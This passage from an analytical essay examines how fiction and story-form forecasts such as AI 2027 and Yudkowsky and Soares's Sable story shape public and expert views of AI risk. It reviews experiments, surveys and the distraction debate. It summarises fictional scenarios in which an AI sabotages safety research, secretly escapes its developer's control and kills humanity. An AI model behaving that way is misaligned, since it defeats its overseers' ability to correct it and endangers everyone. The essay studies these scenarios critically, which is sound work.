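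The experiment with the Thai protests gives weaker support than the other two. *The Hunger Games* raised the rating for armed rebellion by only five points compared with seeing nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when Jones and Paris compared the fiction with the real news. Across all three experiments, though, *The Hunger Games* raised the rating from 20 to 27, and a difference that large in a sample of 550 is unlikely to be due to chance.

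Ratings for civil disobedience barely changed, perhaps because they were already above 70. Participants did not lose trust in politicians or feel less able to influence politics, although people often worry that dark fiction makes its audience cynical.

These results concern moral judgments, and the experiments did not test whether anyone's expectations changed. A person can learn from *The Hunger Games* that fighting a tyrant can be justified without expecting a tyrant to come to power. The results are more relevant to Hughes's warning that apocalyptic movements can turn violent. A film about rebels fighting a ruthless AI company might make sabotage seem more acceptable, but no participant watched such a film. Jones and Paris think fiction is very unlikely to cause political violence by itself, because such violence depends on grievances, resources and opportunity.

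Before the experiments, the researchers asked eight small groups of school and college students why they liked dystopian fiction. Some said that its rebellious feel made them angry and ready for action, and that it showed ordinary people challenging the status quo. Preventing extinction might have the same appeal, although extinction itself would leave nobody to rebel.

### What people fear

Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes about military AI, has wondered whether we would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes him as saying the films constantly influence debate on the subject.

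The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested a version of this idea and described the results in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human making the decision. They compared responses to a neutral description with responses to "killer robots", the term campaigners use. They also asked everyone which science-fiction films they had seen. Half answered this before giving their views on the weapons, which reminded them of the films, and half answered it afterwards. Neither the phrase nor the reminder significantly changed views across the sample as a whole.

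People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. Young and Carpenter could not randomly assign people to years of watching films, so this link does not show that the films caused the opposition. People who already distrust powerful machines may enjoy stories that portray them as dangerous. An interest in technology could also lead someone both to watch *The Matrix* and to read articles about drones, and the articles could explain the opposition.

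Heavy viewers were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first. Selection can't easily explain this difference, because the order of the questions did not depend on people's tastes. The difference suggests that fans draw on films when they think about weapons. However, it appeared only among the keenest viewers, and findings about a small part of a sample are often flukes.

If the finding is real, it matters more for technologists than for the public. Few participants mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. But AI researchers and founders are probably much keener on science fiction than the average American, so the public's answers don't rule out its influence on technologists.

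Duan, Ma’rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024), in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI. Their evidence is much weaker than that conclusion suggests. They started with 1,650 studies, kept eight or nine (they give both numbers), and judged most of those to be of medium quality. Some don't measure fiction's effect on anyone. One sorts more than 300 works into types of hope and fear, and another compares how Chinese and American newspapers wrote about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

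A national survey in the review found a correlation of 0.06 between watching science fiction and being afraid of robots and AI. A correlation that small means differences in viewing account for less than half of one per cent of the differences in fear. Even this link could be due to selection, since people who already fear robots and AI may choose to watch more science fiction.

A film can also make people more comfortable with robots. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 people to watch either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief who befriends his robot helper, or a film without a robot. Those who saw *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of humanlike robots afterwards. People with a clearer idea tended to feel more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. The pattern held two weeks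 later. The sample was a small group of mostly female students, and the effect on willingness was indirect, but the result suggests that a film's influence depends on what its robots do.

### What people think is likely

In February 2024, researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults about two technologies that exist only in fiction: copying a human mind into a computer and transforming another planet so that people can live there. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex, education, politics and several other differences. They also rated the transformation of a planet as more likely to happen, but overall viewing was not clearly linked to whether people expected mind copying.

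This result is surprising if science fiction mainly spreads fear. The television series *Black Mirror* has shown copied minds being enslaved and tortured, which is unlikely to make the technology appealing, though perhaps even a horrifying story can make it look possible. But following science and technology news was also associated with higher support and stronger expectations for both technologies, and these associations were larger than those for science fiction. The survey also can't separate influence from selection, since people who already want to live on Mars are presumably more likely to watch films about it.

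None of these studies tested the effect that matters most to the critics, which is whether a film about the end of the world makes the end of the world seem more likely. The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could show some people a film about an AI takeover and others a film about something else, ask both groups for a probability, and ask again a month later. (Forecasters also write catastrophe stories of their own, and using those as evidence is a separate problem.)

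### What people can imagine

The closest substitute for that experiment is *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), which reports interviews with 60 undergraduates in Budapest, half before ChatGPT came out and half about two years after. None was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The students described a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, without having to consider how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they said what they expected.

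Most participants in Vicsek and Pinter's study found it easier to describe a bad future than a good one. One pictured everything in flames and a civil war between humans and robots. Another just said, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were usually vague, or resembled the present with more conveniences, such as robots that cook and wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and blame it on a lack of hopeful stories.

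Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

Yet the students rarely treated films as predictions. Most thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it enormously. Only two considered them highly realistic, and six considered them completely unrealistic. Students who thought the worst scenarios were partly possible usually placed them 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed relentlessly gloomy.

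Several students gave the scenarios less credence because they made good stories, pointing out that a film needs conflict to attract an audience, which counts against a simple version of Bostrom's good-story bias. The students may have overestimated how well they resist the films' influence, as people often do with advertising. But if they were right, dystopian films could make warnings less believable. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film plot. Christiano's forecast of a takeover within three years would sound especially odd to someone who associates takeovers with the twenty-second century.

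The interviews can't show that films caused the imagination gap. Vicsek and Pinter had no comparison group of people who had grown up without such films, and trouble may be easier to describe than contentment. Their sample of sixty students in one city was also small and unusual.

Most of the bad futures students described, such as wars, dictatorships and people with nothing useful left to do, fell short of extinction. This fits Mudd's argument that catastrophes often become harder to imagine as they grow. Film-makers have produced many images of people fighting robots, but very few of a world with nobody in it.

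Experience with AI also seemed to weaken the influence of films. In the earlier interviews, students often relied mainly on science fiction. By 2024, many had used ChatGPT or similar programs, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by computers. People can't experience extinction in this way, so stories may continue to shape how they picture it long after they have stopped relying on stories to understand chatbots.

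Some scholars share Vicsek and Pinter's dissatisfaction with the available stories. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics, who complained that stories present AI as either a threat or a cure for everything. Chubb and colleagues want more realistic stories about everyday uses, whereas Vicsek and Pinter want more ambitious utopias. The academics gave their opinions about how stories affect the public, and nobody measured whether they were right.

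### A film in the White House

A story that hardly affects the average viewer can still have large effects if it impresses a president. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into an American military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan saw it at Camp David the weekend it came out. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* reports that on 8 June he summarised the plot for cabinet members and congressmen and asked, "Could something like this really happen?" According to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), he got his answer a week later: "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

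In 1984 the White House issued a directive, NSDD-145, that called for a coordinated effort to protect the government's computers and telecommunications. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) describes it as the first White House directive on hacking. Members of Congress also watched clips of *WarGames* at hearings on a law against hacking.

The film got Reagan's attention, but he asked his officials to check its warning rather than relying on it as evidence. The journalist Fred Kaplan, who uncovered much of this history, told Knowledge at Wharton that the computer scientist Willis Ware had written about the danger some 15 years earlier. The film's writers had consulted Ware, so Reagan was responding in part to a specialist's warning. The measures that followed addressed hacking but not the film's more memorable threat, a computer that can't tell a game from a nuclear war.

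Reagan was less careful with the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The science-fiction writers Jerry Pournelle and Larry Niven led a group of authors and aerospace professionals who sent him reports on space policy. According to New America, he used language from these reports when he announced the plan in 1983, and he had barely consulted his own experts, if at all. The government spent billions of dollars and got very little that could stop a missile. Two more famous science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, criticized the plan. Pournelle and Niven influenced Reagan mainly as advisers rather than through their novels. Some people speculate that the idea for the shield came from a death ray in a film Reagan had acted in.

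### The stories technologists grew up with

An essay republished by Stuff (2026) asserts that fiction shapes how scientists, policymakers and funders understand science. Musk, for example, has described himself as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", a Scottish novelist who wrote about a rich, peaceful society run by benevolent AI. Big Think points out that Banks's society has no room for powerful billionaires except in the most backward corners of the galaxy. Like other readers, Musk evidently took only some of the novels' ideas.

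Yudkowsky has written that he found his life's work at 16, when he read a collection by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In a note on one of the stories, Vinge explained why no author could write convincingly about a mind far greater than a human one, and this made Yudkowsky want to build such a mind. Fiction may therefore have attracted him to the subject, but it doesn't explain why he later came to fear it.

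*Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022) describes interviews with 20 AI researchers in Britain. One said that Asimov's robot stories were a key influence on their wanting to specialise in robotics. Another's team read William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* and decided that their software needed a cooler interface, though the book had not given them their research ideas. Fiction can also help hold a group together. A leading research centre had named two communal areas after Asimov and Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read them. Dillon worries that this may put off newcomers with different tastes.

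She adds that claims of direct influence are very rare and often turn out to be apocryphal or exaggerated. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a magazine, not in a story as people often say. In a better-documented case, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, spent six months trying and failing to design a space elevator like the one in Clarke's fiction.

There is much less systematic evidence about experts than about students and the public. Dillon and her co-author describe their interviews in *What AI researchers read* as a pilot study. *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers* draws on interviews with 14 people at a NASA centre. For *Evidencing the Interaction Between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations*, Stanway (2022) carried out two surveys of British astronomers because strong statistical evidence of a link between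 the two was missing, but astronomers are not AI researchers. None of these studies tests whether fiction changes an expert's estimate of a risk.

Interviews are also limited evidence of fiction's influence. A roboticist who loved Asimov as a child can easily cite him to explain her career, but nobody interviews the people who loved him just as much and became accountants. It would be more useful to compare AI researchers who fear extinction with those who don't. If both groups read the same novels as teenagers, the novels might explain why they went into AI, but not why only some of them think it could kill everyone.

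## Forecasts told as stories

Some forecasters write stories about AI killing everyone. In 2025 a small team published *AI 2027*, a scenario with specific dates that runs from clumsy AI assistants to possible human extinction in 2030. The same year, Yudkowsky and Soares gave a third of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a story about an imaginary AI called Sable. Both groups hoped a concrete story would make the danger easier to grasp, but a story can also make a forecast seem more likely than it is.

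### Good-story bias

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom called this tendency good-story bias. He reasoned that if films, television and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overrate the scenarios that make good stories. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and no successor. Heroes fighting off robot warriors are more fun to watch, so people may take a robot war too seriously and dismiss sudden extinction as far-fetched. Correcting for the bias means treating a robot war as less likely and sudden extinction as more likely. Bostrom thought this might raise the estimate of total existential risk rather than lower it.

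That last step is doubtful, because many safe futures would also make dull films, such as one in which AI becomes ordinary office software and committees debate its regulation for forty years. Correcting for the bias should make those futures more believable too. Bostrom also supposed that the bias exists, without testing it in an experiment. Some of the students interviewed in Budapest were already correcting for it.

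Yudkowsky makes a related complaint in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. When he brings up advanced AI, he writes, people mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. They treat the war in *The Terminator* as a historical case, as though it had happened on another planet, even though they don't believe the films and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, when the war was due to start. Yudkowsky once did the same. When someone cited a character in a Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character was fictional.

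He also points out that a novelist can't say "I don't know". To show why, he wrote a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. A real novelist has to choose one weapon, and a forecaster who writes a story has to make similar choices throughout.

### Why detail persuades

Extra detail should make a forecast less likely, but people often feel that it does the reverse. Yudkowsky describes an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman carried out on professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave significantly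 higher probabilities. This is impossible as a matter of logic, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension:

P(invasion and suspension) ≤ P(suspension)

Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion presumably made the suspension easier to believe by giving a reason for it. Perhaps the first group guessed too low because it hadn't thought of a reason, in which case the added detail was useful as well as misleading.

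The fallacy can also affect what people will pay. Researchers asked groups of business students who were about to travel to Bangkok how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, the students offered $17.19 for cover for the flight home, $13.90 for both flights, and $7.44 for the whole trip.

Long stories make the problem worse. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance of the whole scenario is

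0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A forecast told as a story can be more likely false than true even when every step sounds nearly certain. If the story has twenty steps, each 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that they all happen is 12%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that sceptics make this objection to AI scenarios, while supporters reply that a detailed scenario forces critics to name the step they find implausible.

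### Many routes to one ending

A story can be very unlikely even if its ending is not. If a hundred different accounts of an AI takeover each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming true, the chance of a takeover is 10%. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. For seven independent events that each have a 10% chance, it is 52%. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is such a case because any of several disasters could cause it, though he admits that a list of alternatives makes for an "unpoetic-sounding prophecy".

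Anyone can also make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. A friend who is coming to dinner has to remember the date, leave work on time, catch the train and find the house. Ten such steps at 90% each give a 35% chance that she arrives, but friends usually do arrive. The estimate is too low because she can take a taxi if she misses the train, and because the tenth step is almost certain once she has managed the first nine. Sceptics can also go wrong by relying on a long story, for example if they argue that a technology is safe because of five separate safeguards, all of which have to work.

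However, if every route to a disaster depends on the same step, the disaster can't be more likely than that step. Every story about an AI turning on humanity requires an AI whose goals conflict with ours. If the chance of building one is 20%, the chance of this kind of disaster is at most 20%, however many stories there are. The argument should therefore be mostly about the steps the stories share, which are often less vivid than the rest.

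### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI to speed up its own research. By early 2027 its systems can do nearly all of its programming, and China steals the best one. Each system helps build a better one, and by the end of the year the newest far surpass humans at every mental task. Staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and someone quits and leaks a memo to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down.

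The story has two endings. In the first, the race continues, robots build factories that make more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the second, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer kind of AI, which turns out to do what people want. A small group of executives and officials ends up with enormous power.

On the AXRP podcast episode *50* (2026), Lifland, one of the team, explained why they chose to write a story. He said people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like. He also thought a scenario would feel more real than an abstract argument, and that more people would finish it. The team had Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrite its drafts to make them more engaging.

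Writing a story also tested whether the team's ideas fitted together. Lifland and his colleagues tried to write a happy ending that would hold up even if making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but they couldn't find a version of world politics that made it believable. They could easily have missed that problem if they had only listed separate probabilities.

The foreword to *AI 2027* calls it "one of many possible futures". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably move more slowly. Between the start of the project and publication, Kokotajlo's median date for the burst of self-improvement had moved from 2027 to 2028, and other members of the team had later dates. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would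 have been annoying. A forecaster could give 2027 only a 20% chance and still consider it the most likely year, if every other year had a lower chance.

Other parts of the story are also less certain than they look. Lifland recalled giving the AI's particular goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. He puts the chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill all humans at less than 50%, because keeping them alive might take very few of its resources. A reader of the first ending might not realise that he thinks humans would more likely than not survive such a takeover, even if they never regained control.

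The team had a reason to include dramatic events besides attracting readers. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who chooses the likeliest outcome every month will always leave it out, although the chance that it happens within two years is slightly over half. A story made entirely of likely steps can therefore be unrealistically calm. But a forecaster could use the same reasoning to excuse adding almost any exciting event, and readers can't easily tell which additions are justified.

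### How the early predictions did

Because the scenario has dates and numbers, people can check it. The team did so in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and again that summer in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of the results were:

| Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| A score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 74.5% |
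| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company in late 2025 | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals | Two months at most |
| AI automates much of coding in early 2026 | Close to what happened, in the team's view |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |

In February the team estimated that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. By the summer it put the figure at 70% to 90%. If progress continued at 75% of the predicted pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027, a few months later than predicted.

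This is a good record, but the team graded its own predictions, and the result depends on the method. In February, averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have raised the pace from 65% to 75%. A more serious problem, raised in a discussion on Second Thoughts, is that the story depends most on how much AI speeds up its own development. The team estimated that this speed-up was only 17% of what it had predicted. One team member replied that nobody can observe the speed-up directly, and that the figure is so low mainly because the team has since lowered its estimate of the speed-up in April 2025.

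*AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, also checks the predictions, giving each its own page with evidence for and against. Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the team's models before publication and expected everything to take longer, but they now find many of the predictions "scarily close" to reality (FutureSearch, 2026).

Most of these checks concern software, money and competition between companies. They provide much less evidence about whether AI will turn against people, the part that made the scenario famous. Readers may also notice loose matches and forget the misses. For example, events loosely resembled the leaked memo and the committee's vote in the story when Coxon resigned in September 2026 and the leading companies began to slow down. But Coxon posted a public warning, whereas the memo in the story revealed evidence of sabotage, and no actual committee of officials and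 executives voted on what to do.

A selection effect also makes Kokotajlo's reputation hard to assess. In 2021 he wrote a similar scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which he correctly predicted American limits on chip exports and training runs costing 100 million dollars, but wrongly expected a surge of AI propaganda. The scenario was impressive, but people paid attention to his next one partly because the first had done well, and other people's failed scenarios from 2021 are much harder to remember.

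### A date that people remembered

*AI 2027* attracted more attention than its team expected, and much of that attention focused on the year. Lifland thinks the title was partly responsible. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had implied it was confident about 2027. The Guardian ran a headline saying that a leading expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity". Some articles also exaggerated how far the team's views had moved by comparing the year it had previously considered most likely with a different kind of estimate from its new model.

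Academics made similar mistakes. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, wrote that both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book claim superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, but neither makes that claim. The *AI 2027* team deserves some of the blame because it put a year in the title of an uncertain forecast and waited until November 2025 to add a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year.

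Kokotajlo's forecast kept changing. In January 2026, his median date for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work was December 2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April his median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November he told Patel there was a slightly better than even chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. Anyone who dismissed the scenario in January because its lead author had abandoned 2027 would have had to reconsider.

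The team's next scenario, *AI 2040*, also has a year in its title. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) added "Plan A" to the title to make clear that the scenario is a recommendation, though headlines may well leave that out.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares avoided this problem by giving their story no date. In it, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and has it work on many mathematical problems. Sable secretly escapes Galvanic's control, a pandemic follows in several waves, and eventually everyone dies.

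In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story "isn't a prediction" and that any single path soon becomes very improbable. They think the ending is much easier to predict because most paths lead to it. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they write that ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing, but they lacked the time and space. They set the story in the near future because that was easier to write, and left out the strange details that real events would contain. They call the result "more plausible, and thus less realistic". The conjunction fallacy involves the same difference between how plausible a story seems and how probable it is.

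Retelling can make a story even neater. AI in Context's 40-minute video based on the book simplifies or drops several plot points and changes some of Sable's abilities to resemble those of existing AI.

The book became a bestseller and divided reviewers. Ian Leslie wrote in the Observer that its authors told their story with "barely suppressed glee", which is what critics of doom-mongering would expect, though he also found it "a lot of fun". Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that the book offers parables and a fictional AI, Sable, but no theory that data could refute. Mechanize is a company that wants to automate work, so it has a stake in the debate, but its complaint about Sable is fair because the story has no dates or measurable steps that anyone could check against events in 2026.

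Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, and that the story only illustrates them. The disputed steps in those arguments therefore matter more than anything Sable does. A review in Lawfare lists three open questions: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Almost every version of the story depends on the answers to the first two. If alignment turns out to be easy, for example, Sable's story fails, and so do most of the hundred unwritten ones.

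The risk may still be large even if these steps are doubtful. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander argues that it is hard to get the chance of the full nightmare within a decade below 5% to 10%. That is far from the certainty in the book's title, but it would be enough for the argument from the stakes.

Yudkowsky and Soares invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. They expect such stories to depend on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The exercise is useful because it could reveal an assumption the reader hadn't noticed. But convincing detail would make a happy story, too, seem more likely than it is.

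## Whether extreme risks draw attention away from ordinary ones

*AI 2027* and the story of Sable brought the danger of extinction to people who would never have read a technical paper about it. Critics worry that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms, an idea called the distraction hypothesis.

Concern about extinction could draw attention away from ordinary risks at three levels. Individuals who hear about extinction might stop caring about biased software. In public debate, newspapers and politicians might have room for only one kind of AI story. Institutions such as companies, universities and foundations might fund work on extinction risk with money that would have gone to work on present harms.

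### The argument in Nature

In June 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared, the journal Nature published *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, the editorial that Price later answered. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The editorial called for future meetings, including a summit that Britain was planning, to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) objected that the editorial dismissed the danger without engaging with it.

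Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning of Nature and similar critics as an explicit argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. Hype and investment increase, executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and politicians concentrate on future AI when they propose laws.
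2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They also note that executives dominate policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in 2024 but vetoed the one on catastrophes.

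They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. This seems right about the general pattern, though they go too far in saying there is no evidence that talk of extinction increased investment. It helped Anthropic raise its first two large rounds of funding. The Californian veto is also ambiguous, because legislators had already spent months on the bill. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction.)

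Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias might want a company to clean its training data, while someone worried about a superhuman system might think this does nothing to make such a system safe. A team with time for only one project has to choose which concern to address.

The advice in Nature's headline to stop talking about doomsday also depends on the premise that extinction deserves less attention than whatever it displaces. Some distraction from other problems would be justified if Hubinger is right that the risk is above 10% within a decade, but even a little would be a waste if the risk is negligible. People who disagree about the odds will therefore keep disagreeing about whether the distraction is justified, even if they agree on how much of it there is.

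### What headlines about extinction do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis on individuals. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and preregistered each one by recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

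Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction. One group saw only headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another saw only headlines about present harms, and a third saw only headlines about benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same style. Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on three questions:

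- capability: how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it
- likelihood: how likely the outcome is within ten years
- impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened

Participants in the June experiment worried more about present harms than about existential risks, which they rated lower for both capability and likelihood. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential risks could end humanity. This looks like another case of scope neglect.

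Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. P is roughly the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
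| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 in February (adjusted P below 0.01) | Up 0.12 (adjusted P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Up 0.36 in May (adjusted P = 0.37) | Up 0.07 (adjusted P = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Down 0.42 in May (adjusted P = 0.051) | Up 0.11 (adjusted P = 0.67) |

Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these figures because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many will produce some striking results by chance. After the adjustment, the fall in impact in May is just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold.

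A thousandth is not a good reason to dismiss that fall. Critics would predict it, and the obvious explanation is that a biased hiring program may seem less serious to someone who has just read five headlines about the end of humanity. But the fall did not recur in the larger June experiment. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a scale with a nine-point range. An effect of that size may exist, but it would hardly justify Nature's alarm.

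The experiments measure concern better than attention, because a participant could rate every danger a ten. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the dangers, which forces a choice, but their main analysis uses the ratings. Another problem is that the control group read nothing, whereas a person who opens an article about extinction might otherwise have opened one about deepfakes. A better comparison would be between people who read about extinction and people who read about present harms. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with the coverage of September 2026.

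In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) also think the experiments count against a simple version of the hypothesis that extreme risks draw individuals' attention away from ordinary ones. In their view, the experiments leave open how extreme risks affect political agendas, funding and regulation.

### Whether public debate moved on

University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper in which academic ethicists argue that talk of extreme AI risks distracts public debate from present harms. They accuse technology leaders of monopolising the discussion, and journalists of inviting them to. If they are right, interest in present harms should have fallen, or at least grown more slowly, after the risk of extinction from AI became a major news story in spring 2023.

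Swoboda and colleagues rely on an analysis, posted on an online forum late that year, of whether extreme risks draw attention away from ordinary ones. Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" all rose after the spring, and prominent critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

Interest in AI of every kind was growing at the time, which could have hidden some distraction, so the analyst used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary, searches about copyright were about 0.3 standard deviations lower than expected, though they still grew more than searches for any other topic on the list. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against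 biased software, were about 0.3 higher than expected. Most other topics showed no clear effect. The estimates are reliable only if no other event affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in such a busy year, so even the copyright result is weak evidence.

Funding for work on present harms didn't stop either. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave another $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work. However, foundations plan grants many months ahead, and the analysis appeared too soon to detect a slow change. The analyst also worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction.

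The evidence from government policy is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. But at the British summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and domestic bodies were already handling those problems. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to a climate summit that leaves out local air pollution.

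The summit is the critics' best example, because places were limited and the organisers chose whom and what to include. But without the alarm about extinction, Britain might not have held a summit at all, in which case the people who study bias did not lose seats because of it.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype, once argued that worrying about extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. In 2025, in response to the paper by Hoes and Gilardi, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought that neither individuals nor groups that try to influence policy had been distracted in this way. He also thought that the people worried about extinction and those worried about present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, although they were generally unwilling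 to work together.

Some people who fear extinction now make the opposite complaint, that arguments about bias have made the Trump administration suspicious of anything called "safety", which makes it harder to get warnings about catastrophe heard.

### What companies and universities study

Distraction would be easiest to understand in research, because researchers have little time to spare. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared papers by five leading AI companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI as safety and reliability research, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

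The companies' safety work was mostly about alignment and pre-release testing. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses of AI, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "persuasion". Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers contained any of these words. Hardly any company papers dealt with how chatbots influence people's behaviour, and no paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

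Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, which in their view treats the model itself as the source of danger and puts speculative disasters ahead of what happens when people use it. Their counts don't separate the two explanations, but the details offer some clues. This table converts some of them into papers per thousand, after dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions:

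| Subject | Companies | Universities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
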